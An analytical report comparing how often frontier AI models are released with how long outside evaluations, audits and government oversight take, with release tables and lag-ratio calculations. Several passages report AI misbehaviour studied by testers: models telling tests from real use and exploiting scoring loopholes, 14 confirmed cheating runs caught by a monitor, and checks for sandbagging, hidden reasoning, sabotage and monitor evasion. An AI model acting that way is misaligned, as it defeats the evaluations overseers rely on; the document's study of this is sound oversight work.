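# The pace of frontier AI releases compared with the time needed for audits, safety review and democratic oversight

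## What is being compared when AI releases are said to outrun oversight?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and release new ones every few weeks or months. Outside testers, auditors, government agencies and legislatures try to check those models and the companies behind them, which takes from days to years. People who say that releases outrun oversight are comparing these two speeds. Some attribute weak oversight to slow institutions, a claim known as the pacing problem, but scholars dispute how much slowness explains. Judging whether releases outrun oversight first requires deciding which event counts as a release, which process counts as oversight, and how to measure both on the same scale.

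A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it appears. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers have mostly preferred to use the number of computing operations that go into training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify this measure on the ground that companies can estimate it fairly easily, but acknowledge that it is an imperfect proxy for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and adds duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations including later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's summary,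 *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore, by default, be subject to the EU's additional duties but not to California's law.

### The stages of a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process that data for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad general knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower examples and rewards for good answers, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then build the model into a system with a chat window, filters and web access. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs the model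 GPT-5. Developers then deploy the system and later update it, often through further fine-tuning, so that they don't have to repeat pre-training.

Several versions of a model exist before any customer sees one. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that publishes the developer's test results for the model, describes snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. After early signs of unusual capability, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely, to check that it would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026. By 7 April, six weeks later, Anthropic had offered access to a limited set of partner organisations, for cybersecurity work only, and had decided against general release.

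Internal use before release is not new. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) records that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public could use it. The paper also lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that staff appear to have used before the public did.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes releasing a model in stages, starting with a small, selected group and gradually widening access, so that problems can be found while they affect few people. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it released in four sizes over nine months. The method depends on the developer keeping control of the model. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) leaked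 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Which day counts as the release

In the comparisons that follow, "release" means the first day customers or the public can use a new model. The main argument for using this date is that developers announce it and outsiders can check it. Limited access and internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company) are separate terms because their dates matter more for some risks.

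If an outside group had begun a four-week test of Mythos Preview on 24 February, it would have finished two weeks before the April announcement but four weeks after Anthropic's staff started working with the model. Whether that is soon enough depends on which date matters more, which in turn depends on where one expects the harm to arise.

There are decent reasons to expect some harm to occur inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, which may let them read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could distort safety work or poison its successors' training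 data. These arguments concern what could happen, and neither paper measures how often it does. They are enough to show that counting time only from public release leaves out a period that matters.

Researchers even disagree about what "internal deployment" means. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, limits the term to systems available only to the organisation that develops them. Charnock and colleagues object that this excludes models that are sold publicly but also do safety-critical work inside the company. They define internal deployment by the task a model does, so it can continue long after the model's public release.

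Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks (the EU's, California's, New York's and a bill in the US Congress) and found that legal duties apply mainly once a system is released to outside users. California is a partial exception because it requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. Mythos Preview went from first staff use to partner access in six weeks, so a model on the same schedule could complete its internal phase between two summaries.

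Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as "placing on the market", for instance when a model is used in a process that is essential to providing a service to third parties. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It is unclear which of these applies to a model that helps to write its own successor.

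The number of releases also depends on which event is counted. In the EU, anything a company does to its own model after the large pre-training run is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A large update can therefore require a new report in California without counting as a new model in the EU. GPT-2 can be counted as one release or four. Anthropic (2026) later issued a single new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which could fairly be counted as one release or two. People can therefore make the release interval look shorter by counting every variant or longer by counting only pre-training runs.

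### Four kinds of oversight

"Oversight" is at least as broad a term as "release". The table separates four kinds of oversight by who acts, what they examine and their power to stop it.

| Kind | Who acts | What they examine | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer's staff or outside testers | What a model can do, or tends to do | Nothing directly; the developer decides how to respond |
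| Audit | Independent auditors with access to non-public information | A developer's claims, systems and practices, against a standard | Nothing directly; they can withhold a favourable finding that customers or insurers want |
| Government review | A public body | A particular model, before or after release | Whatever the law allows, from nothing at all to a recall |
| Democratic oversight | Legislatures, courts, public inquiries, voters | Companies, public agencies and the rules themselves | Whole practices, through statutes and court orders |

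These kinds overlap because evaluation is defined by the activity and government review by who carries it out. When the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release, they were doing both. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found in this testing before releasing the models, so an examination can change a model even when the developer decides whether to make the fix. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that tests could miss dangerous capabilities because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

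An audit is broader than a test. Brundage and colleagues define it as using deep access to confidential material to check whether a company's specific claims are true, such as a figure for training compute, and to measure its systems and practices against a standard. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment, information security and how managers make safety decisions. Current practice falls well short of this. Most outside assessments rely on public information, and when developers grant more access, they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what gets published.

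Government review varies most in its legal force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to request information, order recalls, require mitigations and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The US bill that Kwon and Casper examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code, data and weights, but they could enforce it only once a company releases the system externally. Legislatures grant these powers. Democratic oversight rarely examines a single model, and it usually influences a release through the agencies and duties that earlier laws created.

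### The lag ratio

One number can express the comparison. Call it the lag ratio:

R = T / I

T is the time an oversight process takes from start to result, I is the release interval, the time between one frontier release and the next, and R = T / I. If a hypothetical review takes 12 weeks and a developer releases a model every 6 weeks, R = 12 / 6 = 2, meaning two newer models have appeared by the time the result arrives.

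When R is not a whole number, it is the average number of new models released during a review. With the same six-week interval between releases, a nine-week review has R = 1.5 and ends one or two models behind, depending on when in the cycle it began. A three-week review has R = 0.5. If it starts on release day, it finishes while the model under review is still the newest, but if it starts at a random moment, it has an even chance of ending after the next release.

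The interval between releases can be measured for one developer or for the whole field, and the difference is large. Suppose six developers each release a model every six weeks, evenly staggered. The field then produces a new frontier model every week, so the 12-week review lasts two release intervals for one developer (R = 2) and twelve for the field (R = 12). The first figure matters to a customer who has already chosen a supplier, while the second matters to a legislator.

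The review time T and the release interval I must also come from the same period. If reviews once took 12 weeks and now take 6, while the release interval has shrunk from 24 weeks to 6, the ratio T/I has risen from 0.5 to 1. Dividing the old review time by the new interval gives 2, which is twice the current ratio. This error is easy to make because figures for slow processes tend to be old by the time anyone publishes them.

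The ratio counts models but ignores how much changes from one to the next. A late review may lose little value if the model's successor is nearly identical. The ratio also ignores changes that happen without a release. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change how they use it. Findings about a company's governance or safety culture stay accurate for longer, and a new model doesn't necessarily invalidate them.

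AI systems used only inside a company may have no distinct releases against which to compare the time oversight takes. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems face no customer pressure for fixed versions, so developers can fine-tune and connect them continuously. To address part of this problem, Charnock and colleagues suggest new benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

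### Delay and capacity

T measures delay, the time one review takes. Capacity is the number of reviews an institution can finish in a year, and either can change without the other.

In the earlier example of a 12-week review and a six-week release interval, eight models arrive over 48 weeks and a single team finishes four reviews, so half the models go unexamined. Two teams working in parallel can review all eight. In general, n teams finish n / T reviews per week while 1 / I models arrive, so keeping up requires at least T / I teams, which is the lag ratio. Adding teams does not shorten each review, so each result still comes 12 weeks after its review began, when two newer models are already out.

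In the reverse case, the process is quick but has too few people. Suppose one team reviews models from all six developers in the earlier example and takes two weeks per review. For any one developer, R is a third, so the team appears to keep up. But the six developers together release 48 models in 48 weeks, and the team reviews only 24. If it takes them in order, the next model to arrive waits 48 weeks before its review starts. This delay comes from a shortage of capacity, and the two-week review time does not include it.

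Capacity currently limits audits. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the field's most urgent challenges is to increase the number of audit providers quickly without losing quality. Charnock and colleagues give an example of the labour involved. David Rein, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

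## How often are frontier models released, and how much changes each time?

From January 2025 to November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a total of 28 flagship models. The median wait for a developer's next flagship was 56 days. Across all three companies, the median gap between release days was 18 days. Either figure can serve as the release interval I in the lag ratio, but both depend heavily on which releases are counted. Counting only whole-number generations, such as GPT-5 and then GPT-6, lengthens the 56-day median to more than a year.

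### Counting flagship releases

The table below includes a model if it had a new name and belonged to the most capable line that its developer sold to general customers at the time. It excludes small or cheap versions (OpenAI's mini, Google's Flash, Anthropic's Haiku), Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models released after Opus 4, higher-effort "Pro" versions of GPT models, updates that kept an old name, and previews for chosen partners. If several models with the same version number came out on the same day, the table includes only the strongest. GPT-4.1 is also excluded because it followed GPT-4.5 and scored no higher.

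Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists release dates up to mid-August 2026. Its dates for Gemini models since November 2025 match Google's *Release Notes* wherever both give one. News reports supply the later dates:

- Claude Fable 5.1: Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported general availability on 1 September.
- GPT-6 Astra: AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* gives 3 September. OpenAI started with selected organisations and promised ordinary subscribers access within days.
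- Claude Opus 5.5: Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* gives 22 September.
- Gemini 4 Argon: Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reproduces a post of 13 October by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.
- Claude Fable 5.2: both Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) and CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) give 9 November.
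- Gemini 4 Carbon: Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) gives 10 November, and KultureGeek's *Gemini 4 Carbon, l'IA la plus puissante de Google, est disponible* confirms the general release.

| Date | Developer | Model | Days since its last flagship | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Feb 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | – | 135.6 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 141.8 |
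| 27 Feb 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | – | 137.6 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 144.6 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 48 | 147.1 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 143.0 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | 144.4 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 113 | 150.0 |
| 13 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 98 | 149.6 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 232 | 153.1 |
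| 24 Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 | 150.0 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 28 | 153.3 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 155.0 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 156.2 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 154.6 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 28 | 156.5 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 155.9 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 49 | 158.7 |
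| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 157.7 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 162.5 |
| 9 Jul 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 161.1 |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 161.6 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 | – |
| 3 Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 | – |
| 22 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | – |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 236 | – |
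| 9 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 48 | – |
| 10 Nov 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 | – |

The median interval between releases is 48 days for Anthropic, 56 for OpenAI and 93 for Google. The median fell from 87 days for intervals that ended in 2025 to about 48 for those that ended in 2026. On Epoch's list, roughly six models a year would meet the same criteria in 2023 and 2024 (in 2023, these were GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 2, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro). Twelve meet them in 2025, and sixteen in the first eleven months of 2026.

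Some of these numbers depend on which models are counted. Google went 236 days without releasing a flagship in 2026, but counting its Flash models would cut its longest gap that year to 89 days. Anthropic's intervals are short partly because it sold two top lines, Opus and Fable, from June 2026. The gaps between Fable versions alone were 84 and 69 days.

Releases also cluster. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a flagship model between 13 and 24 November 2025, after more than three months in which none of them had released one. A team staffed to review one model every 18 days would have had a backlog that fortnight.

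### Leaving out minor versions

Counting only the first model of each whole-number generation gives much longer gaps. GPT-6 came 392 days after GPT-5, Claude 5 came 383 days after Claude 4, and Gemini 4 came 329 days after Gemini 3. This count excludes OpenAI's o3, which had its own numbering. The median is 383 days, nearly seven times the 56 days above. Across the field, the median gap rises from 18 days to 86.

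For a single developer, a 12-week review has a lag ratio of 1.5 under the broad rule and about 0.2 under the narrow one. The same review of the same companies can therefore appear always to finish too late or to finish with most of a year to spare, depending on which rule is used.

The narrow count also shows less acceleration. OpenAI's generations have sped up a lot since the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but Anthropic's gap of 448 days between Claude 3 and Claude 4 was only slightly longer than its next one. Gemini 3 arrived 11 months after the second generation, according to Newsmax's *Google Launches Gemini 3, Embeds It to Search* (2025), and Gemini 4 followed about 11 months later. Most of the acceleration at Anthropic and Google has been in minor versions.

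Whether to count minor versions depends on how much they change, and version numbers are a poor guide to that. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.5 points above Opus 4.1 on Epoch's index, while Fable 5, which began a new generation, scored only 4.8 points above Opus 4.8.

### How long a model stays in the lead

According to Epoch, individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so it combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose models A and B both took an old test, and models B and C both took a newer one. Epoch can use B's two results to estimate how much harder the newer test is, and so compare A and C even though they never took the same test. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty statistically from such overlaps, and learns more about general capability from results on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at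 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field.

GPT-4 topped this index for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch found that no later model has led as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, at just over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times up to June 2026, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports the work of Epoch's Jaeho Lee.

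The phrase "changed hands" overstates the rivalry between companies. Epoch's September 2026 data also shows 17 record-holders after GPT-4, but eight were OpenAI models that beat another OpenAI model. The lead passed between companies nine times, and a company typically kept it for about 11 weeks. The website Globaia counts 12 changes between companies, using Epoch data with a higher top score.

Several changes of leader were also too narrow to be certain. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but Epoch's 90% confidence interval for GPT-5 Pro is more than three points wide. Scores also change between editions as Epoch adds benchmarks; Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven additions to the index in one batch. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the September data, but trails it by 0.3 in the table published with the study of GPT-4's lead. The seven-week figure is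 therefore a decent measure of how closely matched the top models are, but it only weakly indicates how fast a model becomes outdated.

### Do frequent releases mean large changes?

Each change is usually small, but the changes add up quickly. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer). Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis estimated that the pace changed in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. At 14 points a year, the best score rises about 2 points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in most individual scores.

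The release table shows a similar pattern. Among the 19 steps from one scored flagship to the same developer's next, the median gain was 2.4 points, and two newer models scored slightly lower than their predecessors. But GPT-5.5 scored more than 8 points above GPT-5, after five releases over eight and a half months, none of which added more than 3.7 points. A reviewer who compared each model only with its predecessor could have passed all five as modest updates.

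An average can also hide a jump in one skill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with Fable 5.1, which was ten weeks older. The success rate on a simulated two-armed robot rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, and the score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. Computer use improved much less, from 83.5% to 89.3%. Anthropic reported these figures itself and also ran the robotics test. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi found that the model would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. If the danger comes from a few difficult skills, such as finding software vulnerabilities, everyday users may notice little change even when the risk has grown.

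METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the horizon was 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than four months later. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. If the 89-day rate held, the horizon would grow by about 55% in each eight-week release interval.

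The true figure is probably lower, because in March 2026 METR published a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would lengthen the doubling time. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success. If horizons double about every four months, they grow by about 37% in eight weeks. Epoch found that growth on METR's measure also sped up, by about 40%, in October 2024, six months after growth on Epoch's own index did.

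METR warned in May 2026, in its tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The doubling times are therefore good evidence about models up to early 2026, but only an extrapolation for Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Why releases come so quickly

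Competition gives developers a reason to hurry, because the leading models are so close that a single update can change their order. In 2023, the top four models were 97 points apart on Elo ratings, which rank models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the gap was under 25 points by the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index. On the standard Elo formula, voters would have preferred the best of the four to the weakest about 64% of the time in 2023 and less than 54% of the time now.

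Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He was asking Congress to slow the whole industry, so he had an interest in describing the race as tight, but Epoch's scores support this claim. Epoch estimates that even open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of only four months since January 2026.

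Companies want to release often because of competition, and they can do so partly because they reuse base models. Instead of repeating pre-training, a developer can keep post-training the same base model and sell the improved versions. Google was open about this when it was behind its competitors. BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google wanted to release "an early post-training output" of Gemini 4 as soon as possible and continue its fast iterations. Epoch notes that progress on its index sped up around the time developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This timing is consistent with post-training having caused the speed-up but doesn't prove it, and outsiders usually can't tell which versions share a base model.

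AI-written code may be shortening the work too. Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of its code under engineers' supervision, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*. Google says agent-based code submissions by its engineers rose more than 35% once they had Gemini 4 Argon, and that code rollbacks fell by nearly a third, Financial Express reports. Both companies sell coding models, and the share of code AI writes doesn't measure research speed.

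Outside evidence is more limited but consistent with this. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch found that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year, though this covers only one codebase at one company. If AI were already shortening the whole development process, new model generations should also be arriving sooner, but at Anthropic and Google they have barely done so. For now, I would put more weight on competition and further training as explanations.

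### What public dates leave out

Developers use models before releasing them to the public. Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview 105 days before the company released Fable 5, the first version for general use, on 9 June 2026. During those 15 weeks, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to the public, so anyone following only public releases would have missed the model its staff already had. Fable 5 came out alongside Mythos 5, and *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* describes both as updates of Mythos Preview. Early access can be much shorter, though. Newsbricks reports that Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a group of cyber defenders 13 days before its general release.

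A constant head start would shift every date by the same amount and leave the intervals between them unchanged. The public record still understates the pace, because it omits some models. Mythos Preview isn't in the release table because Anthropic never offered it to general customers. Gemini 3.5 Pro is also missing. According to BolNews, Pichai had promised it for June 2026 and Google never released it.

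## How long are outside testers given before a release?

The pre-release testing periods made public since 2025 range from a few days to about two weeks. A two-week evaluation takes a quarter of the 56 days that a developer typically leaves between flagship releases, which gives a lag ratio of 0.25. The ratio is low because the release date is usually the testers' deadline, and they cut the work to fit. Whether two weeks is enough depends on what testers have to do in that time.

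### The steps of an evaluation

METR published a dated log of its November 2025 work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The log is a good guide to how outside testers use their time.

An evaluation starts when the developer gives testers access to a model, usually over the internet. The developer also chooses which version they get. In one evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR received an early checkpoint (a saved copy of a model still in development) on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day, it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published on 19 November. The whole evaluation took two weeks, but METR gathered its main results in the last seven days at most.

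Testers then connect the model to their tasks through a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps on its own. They can prepare the tasks long before they get access. METR tested Codex-Max on 170 existing tasks and already had estimates of how long each would take a person, mostly from contractors who had completed them. New tasks can be slow and expensive to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy those flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

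A model's first scores often understate its ability, so testers try different scaffolds, instructions and amounts of computing power. This process, called elicitation, can change the result a lot. With METR's own scaffold, Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR estimated less than an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. Software can run the variants, but people usually decide what to try next after seeing why the last attempt failed.

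Running the tasks is the easiest part to automate. Testers can run hundreds of attempts in parallel, up to the developer's limit on requests.

Someone then has to check how the model got its results. METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to screen 385 runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff read them and judged 14 to be real cases. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

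Experts also attack the model directly, which developers call red-teaming, or watch it work on problems from their own field. Pattern Labs, a security company, set OpenAI's o3 36 hacking challenges before its release in April 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Judging how much o3 would help an attacker took more than these scores. Pattern Labs also noticed that o3 sometimes mistook small setbacks for serious failures and changed its whole strategy. It concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

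Testers may have to wait for the developer while writing up their results. METR sent OpenAI questions on 5 November, including whether training had put pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, and received the most important answers on 10 November. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval of the text before publishing it. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

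Finally, the developer responds to the test results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing. Each round adds to the total time because a retest can't start until the fix is ready.

| Step | Can software do it? | Can it overlap with other steps? |
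|---|---|---|
| Access | No, the developer decides | No, most other work waits for it |
| Set-up | Partly | Testers can build tasks in advance |
| Elicitation | Partly; people choose what to try | Teams can work on different skills at once, but each attempt builds on the last |
| Running tasks | Almost entirely | Yes, up to the developer's request limit |
| Reading transcripts | Software can search; people confirm | Yes, once the first runs finish |
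| Expert red-teaming | Partly | Yes, alongside the task runs |
| Writing up | Partly | Testers can draft the methods early, but not the conclusions |
| Developer's response | Partly | No, a retest has to follow the fix |

### From six months to a few days

The best-known claim that testing periods have shrunk comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities were discovered only after two months, and that some people testing o3 expected to have less than a week.

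OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then changed before release, and OpenAI answered that these were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

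Eight people is a small sample of testers, and those with complaints are more likely to talk to a reporter. GPT-4 is also an extreme starting point, because OpenAI kept it in-house for an unusually long time. Repeating that six-month test today would take more than three of OpenAI's release intervals. Testers also have newer tools, such as RE-Bench, a set of tasks from November 2024 that METR used for Codex-Max, so a modern test could be much shorter than GPT-4's without being worse.

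How much shorter depends on how much of the work software can do. Let A be the time for work that software can do, s the factor by which automation speeds it up, and H the time for work that people still have to do one step after another. The total time is then:

T = A / s + H

Suppose an evaluation involves 20 days of running tasks and 10 days of reading, probing and writing by people. Making the runs ten times faster cuts the total from 30 days to 12, and making them a thousand times faster still leaves just over 10. Automation alone could explain a fall from six months to under a week only if less than a week of human work remained. OpenAI's reply is a good explanation for some of the reduction, but the testers complained that they lacked time for the human work.

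In July 2026, OpenAI said it had put GPT-5.6 through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", combining human red-teaming with large-scale automated testing. That could be true even if outside testers had less time than before, because automation lets a developer run more tests in fewer days.

Some outside testers also told Axios that month that they had far less time than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Developers often gave them a single access point to share with other testers and capped the number of requests, so they quickly reached the limit and couldn't run large evaluations before the release. A cap like this can cancel out some of the time that automation saves. If an evaluation needs 100,000 requests and the testers' share of the limit is 10,000 a day, it takes ten days however fast the software is.

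Axios didn't say how many testers had told it this or which developers they meant. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows to the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side" and can't easily demand more time. Government institutes test under their own agreements with developers, which are also voluntary.

### What evaluators and developers have stated

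Few published reports specify how much time testers get. The table covers OpenAI models because the company's system card and METR's reports on them are fairly detailed.

| Model | Tester | Stated time | Final version tested? | What the tester could not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | No, earlier checkpoints | Whether o3 was hiding abilities; how well it would do with more elicitation |
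| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Apollo Research | None | OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and launch candidates | Whether o3 would sabotage another model without an instruction to do so |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | None | OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and launch candidates | System card gives no findings |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Yes, in the second week | Whether the model deliberately underperformed; whether progress would suddenly speed up |
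| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | None | Yes | Its time horizon; whether later models might learn to evade monitoring |

Only two of the five entries give a length, both for METR and both about two weeks. METR's testing time did not shrink much between April and November 2025, and there is no 2026 figure to compare with what testers told Axios. METR's 15 days on o3 are longer than the "days" in the Financial Times report. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI gave some testers more time than others, which is likely given how differently testers work.

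METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with only simple scaffolds, and that more elicitation could produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

Time spent testing an early checkpoint, shown in the early-checkpoint column, may not fully count as time testing the final model. An evaluator that had an early version for two weeks and the final one for two days could report either figure as its testing time. OpenAI may be right that its checkpoints are usually almost identical to the final model, but testers have reason to check. According to METR's log, OpenAI discovered a bug eight days into the Codex-Max evaluation and recommended rerunning the tests because of it.

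Publication dates support the idea that a model's release date sets the testers' deadline. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists reports on GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, each dated the day OpenAI released the model. But the report on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 39 days after the model's release, and the one on GPT-5.6 Sol came out earlier than usual, 13 days before general release.

### Why a clean result needs more time

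When testers find no danger, the result is more informative after a longer search, because it only shows that the methods tried so far didn't reveal one. If they do find a danger, one convincing demonstration that others can repeat is enough to establish it.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and testers have a 5% chance of discovering it on any given day. The chance that they miss it for t days is:

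P(miss) = (1 − 0.05)^t

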